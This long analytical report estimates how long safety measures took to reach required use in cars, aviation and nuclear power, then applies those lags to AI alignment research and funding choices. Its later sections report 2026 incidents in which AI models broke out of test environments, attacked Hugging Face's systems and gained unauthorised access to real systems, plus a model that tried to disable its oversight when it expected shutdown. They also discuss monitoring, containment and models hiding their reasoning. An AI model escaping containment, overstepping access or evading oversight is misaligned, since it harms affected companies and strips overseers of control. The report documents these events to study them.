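In March 2013 the NRC's commissioners declined to require filters on vents at once. They ordered vents that would work during a core melt and told the staff to study filtering in a separate rulemaking. The later analysis found that the risk to any individual near a plant was already far below the NRC's safety goal, partly because people would have time to leave. In August 2015 the commissioners ended the rulemaking. Plants instead planned to add water during an accident. The United States still does not require filtered vents, about 40 years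 after the first Swedish plant installed one.

The decision followed from the test, but the test is a poor guide to an accident like Fukushima. Radiation there killed few people if any, but the evacuation displaced well over 100,000, and in 2016 the Japanese government put the total cost at more than 20 trillion yen (about $190 billion). A safety goal based on individual health risk leaves out most of that loss. The NRC's cost-benefit analysis does count property damage, but its result depends heavily on the assumed frequency of accidents. By the end of 2011, five power reactors worldwide had melted down in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation, or roughly one per 3,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the filter would break even by preventing less than $2 billion of damage in a meltdown.

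The worldwide rate is too high for American plants, since it includes Chernobyl, which had a very different design, and predates the portable equipment. Filters would also have done less at Fukushima than the total cost suggests, because the largest release probably came from Unit 2, which operators never managed to vent. The commissioners' choice was reasonable if the water can reach the core in a real accident, but at $15 million per reactor, a filter would have been fairly cheap protection in case it can't.

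### The rewrite ordered in 2025

The executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations and issue the final rules by November 2026. The order did not amend the backfit rule, which the commission can change only through rulemaking, but it calls for strict limits on when the NRC can demand design changes once a reactor is under construction. Those limits would give builders more of the protection from backfits that operating plants have.

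The order also directs the NRC to reconsider its assumption that risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. That assumption lets analysts add up tiny doses across millions of people, as they did to justify the station blackout rule. If the agency dropped the assumption, the calculated benefit of most backfits would shrink, and fewer would pass the test even if section 50.109 stayed the same.

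The test applies when the NRC adds a requirement but generally not when it lets plants stop meeting one. If the rewrite removes a requirement and the NRC later wants to restore it, the agency will have to show that doing so would substantially increase protection at a justified cost, unless an exception applies.

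## Combining the cases into a range

Twelve of the measures described so far have a last compliance date or something close to one. They took between 7 and 54 years to get from the first documented hazard or idea to that date, with a median of 27 years. The median is sensitive to which cases are included and which ones an analyst never hears about.

### Every case by stage

Each cell gives a stage's dates and its length in years. Where the record does not separate the stages, the research column gives their combined length. A "c." marks a date that is uncertain by a few years.

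| Measure | Research | Entry | Rule | Compliance | Turnover | Lag to last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | 1952–1968: 16 | 1968–1973: 5 | 1973–1991: 18 | 1991–1998: 7 | 1998–2016: 18 | 46 |
| Stability control | 1983–1992: 9 | 1992–1995: 3 | 1995–2007: 12 | 2007–2011: 4 | 2011–2034: 23 | 28 |
| Automatic braking | c. 1995–2006: 11 | Included | 2006–2024: 18 | 2024–2029: 5 | 2029–2051: 22 | 34 |
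| Ground-proximity warning | c. 1968–1974: 6 | Included | Included | 1974–1975: 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Collision avoidance | 1956–1981: 25 | 1981–1986: 5 | 1986–1987: 1 | 1987–1993: 6 | 0 | 37 |
| Terrain maps | 1983–2000: 17 | Included | Included | 2000–2005: 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Fuel-tank inerting | 1963–c. 2003: 40 | c. 2003–2008: 5 | Included in entry | 2008–2017: 9 | 0 | 54 |
| Cargo-hold fire protection | 1988–1998: 10 | Included | Included | 1998–2001: 3 | 0 | 13 |
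| Crew training, large airlines | 1972–1979: 7 | 1979–1981: 2 | 1981–end of 1995: 15 | 1996–1998: 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Crew training, charter operators | 1972–1979: 7 | 1979–1981: 2 | 1981–2011: 30 | 2011–2013: 2 | 0 | 41 |
| Three Mile Island plan | 1977–1980: 3 | Included | Included | 1980–1990: 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Station blackout | 1975–1983: 8 | 1983–1981: −2 | 1981–1988: 7 | 1988–1994: 6 | 0 | 19 |

Turnover is zero where a rule covered people or equipment already in service. The Three Mile Island row ends when plants had met 99 percent of the requirements, because the plan had no single deadline. The braking row uses the 2029 deadline, which is still in force.

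In order, the twelve lags are 7, 13, 13, 19, 22, 26, 28, 34, 37, 41, 46 and 54 years. The median is 27 years, and the middle half of the cases runs from about 16 to 39 years. If we count until 95 percent of units in service have the safety measure, the three car lags become 51, 56 and 64 years and the median rises to 31.5.

| Stage | Cases | Median | Range | Cars | Aviation | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
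| Research | 6 | 12.5 | 7 to 40 | 12.5 | 25 | 8 |
| Entry | 5 | 3 | −2 to 5 | 4 | 3.5 | −2 |
| Rule | 7 | 15 | 1 to 30 | 18 | 15 | 7 |
| Compliance | 12 | 5 | 1 to 10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Turnover | 12 | 0 | 0 to 23 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag to last deadline | 12 | 27 | 7 to 54 | 34 | 26 | 16 |

These medians use only the stages that can be dated separately, and the two crew-training rows share one research stage and one entry stage. The medians of the first four stages add up to 35.5 years, well above 27, so a forecaster should not add them to get a total.

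The estimate should be shorter for someone who already has a working remedy. Seven cases have a date for that point, and they took 11, 12, 14, 19, 19, 30 and 34 years from then to the last deadline, with a median of 19.

### How much twelve cases can support

If the twelve were independent random draws from all safety measures, the true median would lie between the third-lowest and third-highest values, 13 and 41 years, with about 96 percent confidence. The next measure would have an 85 percent chance (11 in 13) of falling between the lowest and highest values. So even on these generous assumptions, the sample supports saying only that a measure will probably take between 7 and 54 years.

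The assumptions are generous. Crew training appears twice, and most of the cases are included because they are well known. The start dates are also debatable. Fuel-tank inerting took 54 years counting from the 1963 explosion at Elkton, but 21 counting from TWA 800.

The industry medians are even weaker. The nuclear median of 16 years is based on two cases. If the station blackout lag were measured to the portable equipment of 2016, it would be 41 years instead of 19, and the nuclear median would rise to 27. The table therefore doesn't show that the NRC is faster than NHTSA.

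### What varied with the lag

Once a rule existed, training took 2 years to put in place, compared with a median of 5 years for hardware. But both training rules took longer to reach than the median of 12 years for hardware rules.

Retrofitting was associated with the largest difference in time. Leaving out crew training, the measures that regulators applied to equipment already in service reached nearly all of it in a median of 19 years, compared with 56 years for the three car measures. But every measure limited to new products is a car measure, so the sample can't separate the effect of retrofitting from other differences between cars and aircraft or reactors.

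Cost is a poor predictor of how long adoption takes. Crew training was cheap for charter operators, yet their rule took the longest. In all twelve cases, the firms that had to comply paid first and then passed on as much of the cost as they could, so the table cannot show what happens when someone else pays first.

Strong evidence did not reliably bring a quick rule, either. NHTSA required stability control less than three years after publishing its first crash results, but took eight years to require automatic braking after comparable evidence. The FAA required crew training without ever showing that it reduced accidents.

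In seven of the twelve cases, some firms had adopted the measure before the rule, and their industries then had a median of 4 years to comply, compared with 6 in the other five. The rule stage starts at first use, so an early rule leaves little time for voluntary adoption. Waiting for that adoption has usually added more years than the shorter compliance period saved.

### Rules that Congress ordered

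NHTSA's early finish on the stability control rule was unusual. The GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) counted 22 rules that Congress had ordered from NHTSA in laws of 2012 and 2015. By 11 April 2022 the agency had issued six, proposed seven, begun work on six more and not started three. The six finished rules missed their legal deadlines by between about 5 months and nearly 6 years. Since the other 16 were still unfinished more than six years after the later law, the median time from order to final rule was over six years. That median excludes the earlier work that persuaded Congress to act.

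NHTSA officials blamed the delays on shifting priorities, complexity and a shortage of staff. Of the 47 rulemakings the agency began between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020, 42 were meant to reduce regulation. A side-impact test for child seats needed a new crash procedure and dummy, and had taken more than ten years. Lawyers working on a rule about recall notices were diverted to the huge Takata airbag recall. The rule on seat belts in motor coaches went fastest, because NHTSA had done most of the research before Congress ordered it. GAO also found that NHTSA properly scheduled the review of its drafts but not the earlier research and drafting.

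The count has since improved. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) lists 34 of 46 mandates from the same two laws as complete by that December, and 4 of 11 from the 2021 infrastructure law. The counts are not comparable, because GAO excluded mandates that involved only minor changes or no real policy decision. The agency may struggle to keep up this pace. It had 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

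Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* argues that some of this delay is useful, because it gave NHTSA time to examine false braking before requiring automatic braking on trucks. That is a fair defence of the delay to the braking rule, but it doesn't apply to a truck tyre rule that, according to the same article, was fairly uncontroversial, was due in October 2015 and has still not appeared.

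### Clogged strainers

If a large pipe broke in a pressurized-water reactor, cooling water would spill onto the containment floor, and pumps would have to return it to the core. Strainers keep debris out of the pumps, but the escaping jet could strip enough insulation and paint from nearby surfaces to block the strainers and cut off the cooling.

The NRC declared this an unresolved safety issue in January 1979. In October 1985 it revised its guidance, wrote to the plants and marked the issue resolved. According to the NRC's *Containment Emergency Sump Performance*, if the staff wanted a plant that replaced its insulation to meet the new criteria, they would have to treat the requirement as a backfit.

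Research on boiling-water reactors then found ways of clogging that the earlier work had missed. According to the NRC's *Issue 191*, the agency took the question up again for pressurized-water reactors in 1996, and calculations in 2001 on 69 representative cases showed that significant debris could build up. In September 2004 the agency sent owners a letter telling them to evaluate their plants. The owners committed to changing the strainers at all but three plants, where they had recently done so. Inspectors finished checking the changes in June 2008, according to the NRC's *Resolution Schedule*.

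Tests in 2005 showed that chemicals in the water could form particles that worsened the blockage, and the NRC widened the evaluations to cover debris that slips through a strainer and lodges in the core. In 2010 the staff rejected tests that the industry said showed less debris. They also rejected the industry's proposal to close the issue on the ground that operators would probably notice a leak before a large pipe broke.

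The NRC closed Issue 191 in July 2019, 40 years after the first listing, because every affected plant had installed larger strainers. The operators of nineteen reactors had also shown that less than 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly would reach the core. For about a dozen other sites, the agency still listed debris inside the reactor as an open question.

An analyst who relied on the 1985 status would record a lag of 6 years. The NRC's table of issues that led to new regulatory documents makes this mistake easy, because it gives no dates and lists the 1979 issue and Issue 191 separately, so anyone counting its entries would count two successes.

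### Cockpit image recorders

Airliners carry recorders for sound and flight data, but no rule requires a camera that records what the pilots do. On 11 April 2000 the NTSB asked the FAA to require crash-protected image recorders by January 2005 on all commercial aircraft that already had to carry both other recorders. A Boeing 767 had crashed off Massachusetts the previous October, killing 217 people, and American and Egyptian investigators disagreed about whether a pilot had crashed it deliberately.

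The Air Current, an aviation news site, traced the correspondence that followed. An advisory committee found the technology feasible in 2001 but wanted privacy concerns settled first. The FAA wrote in 2005 that it had seen no compelling case, and repeated this for 15 years before it too cited privacy and security. Pilots' unions feared that recordings would reach television or the courts, as cockpit sound recordings had. They also argued that video is easy to misread and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

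The unions have a point about the benefit, because a recorder explains a crash without preventing it. Safety improves only later, if investigators learn something that leads to a fix. In June 2025 Australian investigators used cockpit video to work out why a Robinson helicopter had broken up in flight. The causes of similar accidents had been disputed for decades, and Robinson has since been revising its advice to pilots. The company fits the recorders as standard. Most of its customers' pilots have no union, and buyers must agree to share the data.

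The Air Current suggested in July 2025 that the previous month's crash of an Air India 787, in which someone or something moved the fuel switches to cut-off, might finally persuade regulators to require cockpit image recorders. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), published that August, opposed a requirement for airliners but supported one for charter helicopters. Two of the committee's three chairs came from the airlines' trade association and the largest pilots' union, according to the *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Interim Report* (2025). The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also stopped asking for a requirement when it closed a similar recommendation from 2003 as only partly satisfied (*TSB Recommendation A03-08*, 2026).

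In June 2023 a House bill would have required airliners to record 25 hours of both sound and video. The video requirement disappeared within weeks, but the sound requirement became law in 2024, and the FAA issued the rule for new aircraft in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). Both requirements had the same sponsors, aircraft and purpose, which suggests that opposition from the people being filmed has held back video recorders more than cost or engineering has.

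### How unfinished cases move the median

A list of completed adoptions understates the lag because it leaves out slow measures until they are adopted. Suppose ten measures were proposed in 2000, and five take 10 years to be adopted and five take 40. In 2026, an analyst would find only the first five and report a median of 10 years, but the median for all ten is 25. The bias is worst for recent proposals, because only the quick ones have had time to be adopted.

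A median can include unfinished cases because it depends only on the order of the values, so a measure with no expected completion date ranks last. The strainers count as 40 years, and ADS-B In counts as 23, assuming that Congress adopts the Senate's 2031 deadline. Image recorders on airliners rank last. Digital reactor protection and filtered vents, which American regulators have never required, can be added in the same way.

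| Cases counted | Number | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a last deadline | 12 | 16 | 27 | 39 |
| Plus strainers, ADS-B In and image recorders | 15 | 19 | 28 | 41 |
| Plus digital protection and filtered vents | 17 | 20.5 | 34 | 50 |

The first three additions barely change the median, but the last two raise it by six years. The upper quartile rises more, from 39 to 50 years, so leaving out unfinished cases mostly hides how long slow adoption can take.

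Whether to include the last two depends on the forecaster's question. Regulators may have been right not to require them, and a measure that nobody should adopt has no meaningful lag. Leaving them out makes sense for someone asking how long an eventually successful measure takes. But 34 years is the fairer figure for someone funding research today, who doesn't know which kind of result it will produce.

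The sample also leaves out fast adoptions. Many airworthiness directives take effect within weeks, and the NRC issued its first bulletin after Three Mile Island four days after the accident. Including such fixes would make the median much shorter, though they usually apply a known remedy to a known fault and so are weak evidence about new research. GAO's 22 rules are better evidence about the rule stage than any of the famous cases, because a list fixed in advance avoids both distortions.

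## Applying the range to AI alignment research

An alignment idea first documented in 2026 would reach its last compliance deadline in 2053 if it took 27 years, the median of the twelve cases. Much of that time would be spent waiting for rules and deadlines that AI developers mostly don't face. Without those stages, the median in safety engineering is about 12 years for an untried idea, with a range of 6 to 45. A method that already works can reach one developer's products within months, but a competitor that doesn't want it may never adopt it.

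### What other forecasters compare alignment with

No published estimate of the alignment lag appears to draw on the record of safety engineering. People more often compare alignment with science in general, and a common argument on online forums is that a new scientific field takes 30 to 40 years to mature. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published a widely cited list of practical safety problems in machine learning. If the field began that year, it would mature between 2046 and 2056.

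Woods and Ace, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, put more weight on the number of researchers than on elapsed time, and suggest that a newcomer might be only a year from the crucial insight. A reader replied that progress in a field does not closely follow the number of people working in it. Neither side discusses adoption. A mature field can have working remedies that nobody uses, as happened with the airbag in the late 1970s.

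In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology that will spread over decades, as electricity did. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. American factories showed little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around electric motors. The lag they describe is the time AI takes to spread, so a long one would give alignment researchers more time, provided the risks come mainly from deployment, as they believe. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against that belief, because they happened while developers were testing and training models.

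*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses seat belts as a comparison for AI. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars nine years later, in 1968. The report concludes that society has "just a fraction of the time" for AI. It also notes that a belt mainly protects its wearer and that a country can regulate its own car market, whereas individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. The nine-year period excludes the research that led to Volvo's belt.

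Several studies draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power without examining how long those lessons took to learn. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight from voluntary safety measures in the two industries. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations, covers food and medicines as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, found that researchers who look to reactor regulation for ways to oversee AI are quite optimistic about borrowing from it.

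The closest thing to a measured lag comes from Failure First, a research website. It lists 4.5 months from the first Boeing 737 MAX crash to the worldwide grounding, and 22 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers to the main US financial reform law. These intervals start at the disaster, so they leave out all the research before it. They also depend on which response the analyst treats as the endpoint. The site gives roughly four months for Three Mile Island, although the NRC sent its first bulletin after four days.

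### How good the comparison is

Safety engineering most closely resembles alignment in who pays and who benefits, since in both a firm pays to prevent harm that mostly falls on other people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power they use. A competitor that skips monitoring saves that amount.

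*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post, argues that good safety research could leave a more reckless developer in the lead. If no regulation forces everyone to adopt a method, cautious developers adopt it and slow down while reckless ones pull ahead. The argument assumes that safety methods slow developers down. Some do, but training on human feedback made chatbots more useful, and competitors copied it quickly. Forecasters should therefore ask whether a method improves the product. If it does, they should expect it to spread like a better crop variety rather than like the airbag.

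The comparison is much weaker for the research stage. Engineers could crash cars, study the data from the dummies and try again. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this method fails for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to correct the theory. If that is right, none of the twelve cases is a good guide to the research stage, which could take longer than it did in any of them.

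A large enough effort might also shorten the lag. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats it as an open question whether alignment is about as large a project as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. None of the safety measures in the table of lags had a budget close to that.

Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The paper models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. In its main scenario, safety knowledge has to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57. Even if the developer put all its computing power into safety research, this would take at least 17.2 months, and it has at most 30 months before a rival might overtake it. The inputs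 are the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The model also assumes that new knowledge reduces the danger as soon as researchers have it. This scenario leaves at most 12.8 months to spare, before the developer uses any computing power to build the model. A one-year adoption lag would take up nearly all of that time.

Safety engineering is a reasonable guide to how long a remedy takes to reach standard use once it works. For the research stage, it shows little more than that the time needed varies enormously.

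### The five stages in AI

| Stage | Median in the twelve cases | What corresponds in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12.5 years | From an idea to evidence that it works on models like those in use |
| Entry | 3 years | From that evidence to the first product or internal system that uses it |
| Rule | 15 years | Mostly absent, since few binding rules exist and none names an alignment method |
| Compliance | 5 years | The developer's own deadline, unless a law sets one |
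| Turnover | 0, or about 22 for cars | Days for models on the developer's computers; no end for released weights |

AI might shorten the research stage of alignment work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how the company's model Claude developed and tested fixes for alignment failures in other models, with encouraging results. The failures were narrower than those in real products, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains survived long further training. These fixes are roughly where the airbag was after its first good laboratory tests, before Ford's work with child-size dummies.

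The entry stage is short because a developer needs nobody's approval to change how it trains a model and has no factory to retool.

OpenAI's governance framework (2026) cites two legal requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both concern how developers assess, manage and disclose risks, and largely let developers choose their methods. Voluntary uptake is broader. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025. The first such policy appeared in September 2023, so reaching twelve companies took 27 months. But a policy can set an easy standard, as the carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic braking did.

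To set a stricter rule, regulators would first need an objective test, as NHTSA does for cars, and nobody has one for whether a model reliably pursues what its developer intends. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that carmakers have an international standard for the safety of their electronics and that the law requires offshore energy firms to make a documented safety argument, while frontier AI lacks such standards. A funder could shorten a future rule stage by paying to develop tests now.

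AI differs most from the older industries in turnover, the time it takes to replace products already in use. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can replace the old version for every customer within days. It cannot do this if it has released the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the unsafe version. Cars eventually wear out, but copies of a file don't, though people may stop using them as better models appear.

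*The factory gate fallacy*, an online essay, adds that safety also depends on the organisations that use AI, which need people who can evaluate and monitor it. A hospital that connects a model to its records has to set up its own permissions and checks, even if the developer improves the model. The turnover delay therefore nearly disappears only for safety measures that developers build into the model or run alongside it.

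### What AI's own record shows

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human preferences. People compared pairs of the system's attempts at a task, and it learned to produce the kind they preferred. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and video games. In September 2020, an OpenAI team showed that the method improved a language model's summaries, which is a reasonable end point for the research stage. OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its business customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. By the middle of 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had chat models trained on human feedback.

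The research stage took a little over 3 years, the entry stage 16 months, and the spread to the other large developers about 18 months, for a total of 6 years. That is shorter than any lag in the table of twelve cases, but this method had strong commercial appeal, and most alignment methods have less.

Newer methods have moved faster from publication to use, at least at the company that invented them.

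| Method | Published | In use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | June 2017 | OpenAI's default models, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers | December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, two weeks earlier | Slightly negative |
| Constitutional classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers | January 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 months |
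| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | March 2025 | Required for OpenAI's most capable models in all training by trial and error and all evaluations with tools, August 2026 | 17 months |

These lags are too short to use without adjustment. A developer can work on a method privately for a year or more before publishing it, so a lag that starts at publication misses most of the research stage. Deliberative alignment is the clearest example, because the product came out before the paper. Developers also invented or helped invent all four methods, whereas an idea from a university must first find a supporter inside a developer. Strictly speaking, the classifiers prevent misuse and do little to align the model.

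First use can also come well before full use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover conversations with contractors until April 2026. Measured to that date, the lag is 15 months instead of 4. The NRC's early counts of control-room work had the same weakness as the 4-month figure, because a measure can be officially in place and still have gaps.

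The table leaves out methods that never caught on. In 2018 OpenAI researchers proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, so that each exposes the other's errors. Eight years later, no large developer has described debate as a standard part of how it trains its products. Including such cases would make the median much longer than it is for the four successes alone.

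### What changed after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The responses to these incidents show how quickly AI developers adopt safety measures after an accident.

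| Date in 2026 | Change | Time since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own test records for similar failures | 2 days |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces stricter isolation, wider monitoring and a two-week pause in some training | 4 weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces tighter containment, monitoring and rules for outside testers | 6 weeks |
| 18 November | OpenAI reports monitoring of all internal uses that involve tools | 4 months |

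Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research systems, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs remained on hold.

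Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, hardened test environments and stricter controls on training among the changes.

The accident was only one cause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve. The company also had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It already monitored its internal coding agents and main training runs, so the incident mostly led it to extend an existing method to more work. Warnings from tests had been public for over a year without leading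 to changes on this scale. The California report, for example, described an OpenAI model that tried to switch off its oversight in 5 percent of trials in which it believed it was about to be shut down.

Nobody died, so the strict tombstone claim fails here as it did for stability control. A publicised incident still seems to have brought adoption forward, and the effect reached at least one other company within two days. An incident can only have this effect once someone detects it, and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the House of Representatives.

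Containment and monitoring changed quickly because developers already knew how to do them. Alignment itself changed much less. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for this behaviour, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult and calls the subject "unsettled science". Similarly, accidents in aviation led to new rules quickly only when a remedy was ready or nearly ready.

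The quick fixes were also incomplete. In September a configuration error gave a model in training at OpenAI limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop any model in its research systems within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

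Governments moved more slowly. OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its models and internal data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed voluntarily in September. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Members of Congress sent letters, but Congress does not appear to have passed a law in response. A lawsuit or an accord may change what the firms it covers do, but it doesn't bind other developers, so the rule stage had barely begun four months after the incidents.

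### A worked forecast

The forecast for an untried idea starts by leaving out the rule, compliance and turnover stages. Seven histories can be used for this, if crew training is counted once. The time from the first documented hazard or idea to first use was 6 years for station blackout, 9 for crew training, 11 for automatic braking, 12 for stability control, 21 for the airbag, 30 for collision avoidance and 45 for fuel-tank inerting. The inerting figure includes the rule stage, which cannot be separated. The median is 12 years. None reached first use within 3 years, and four did within 15.

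If a method is too costly for developers to adopt voluntarily, the later stages apply again, and the median of 19 years from a working remedy to the last deadline is the better guide. Three of the seven cases used to calculate that median took less than 15 years.

| Work started now | Basis | Likely lag | In use within 3 years? | In use within 15 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a working method to more of a developer's systems | OpenAI's monitoring, Anthropic's classifiers | 4 to 20 months | Probably | Almost certainly |
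| Developing a method that works on language models and improves the product | Human feedback after 2020 | 1 to 3 years | About even | Very likely |
| Spreading a costly method to every developer | Seven cases with a binding rule | 11 to 34 years | Unlikely without an accident | Three cases in seven |
| Testing an untried idea | Seven cases without the later stages | 6 to 45 years | Unlikely | Four cases in seven |

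The likelihoods in the last two columns are judgements, except where they are counts of cases. Each row is based on only a few cases, all of which eventually succeeded, so the odds for a typical new idea are worse. The rows for a single developer don't cover its competitors.

A funder with a 3-year horizon should mostly pay for work that builds on methods that already work. Useful projects would make monitoring cheaper, close gaps in its coverage, help smaller developers adopt it, or produce a test that a regulator could write into a rule. They would also prepare a remedy for the next incident, when firms and officials are most willing to act. Funding an untried idea makes sense on this horizon only if something drastically shortens the research stage. Automated researchers would have to cut the median from 12 years to 3, and even the fastest of the seven cases would have to take half as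 long.

Some funders have even shorter horizons. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety researchers who skip formal papers because they expect human-level AI soon. This saves months, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence for deciding whether a method works, so a developer or regulator may take longer to accept it.

With 15 years, basic research becomes a reasonable bet. Suppose a funder thinks the two horizons equally likely. If an untried idea takes as long to reach use as the seven cases did, it has a four-in-seven chance of being in use within the long horizon and almost none within the short one, or about 29 percent overall. To be as good a bet as a project that is sure to succeed on either horizon, it would have to be about 3.5 times as valuable, or seven times if only half of such ideas ever work. That is a high bar, but an untried idea might meet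 it, because monitoring may stop working on models capable enough to hide their reasoning, while a deeper method might keep working.

Forecasts of AI progress do not rule out either horizon. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites predictions of the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. The median predictions fall between nine months and a year and a half. At the 90th percentile, the shortest is 3.6 years and the longest 15.5. These figures exclude the time until software engineering is fully automated.

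The field has moved towards projects that suit the short horizon. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on robustness, defences, capability control and threats rose from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent. The 2020 figures are consistent with a sample of only 34 papers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Even so, a funder who gives real weight to a 15-year horizon would probably consider theoretical work neglected at 0.6 percent of papers.
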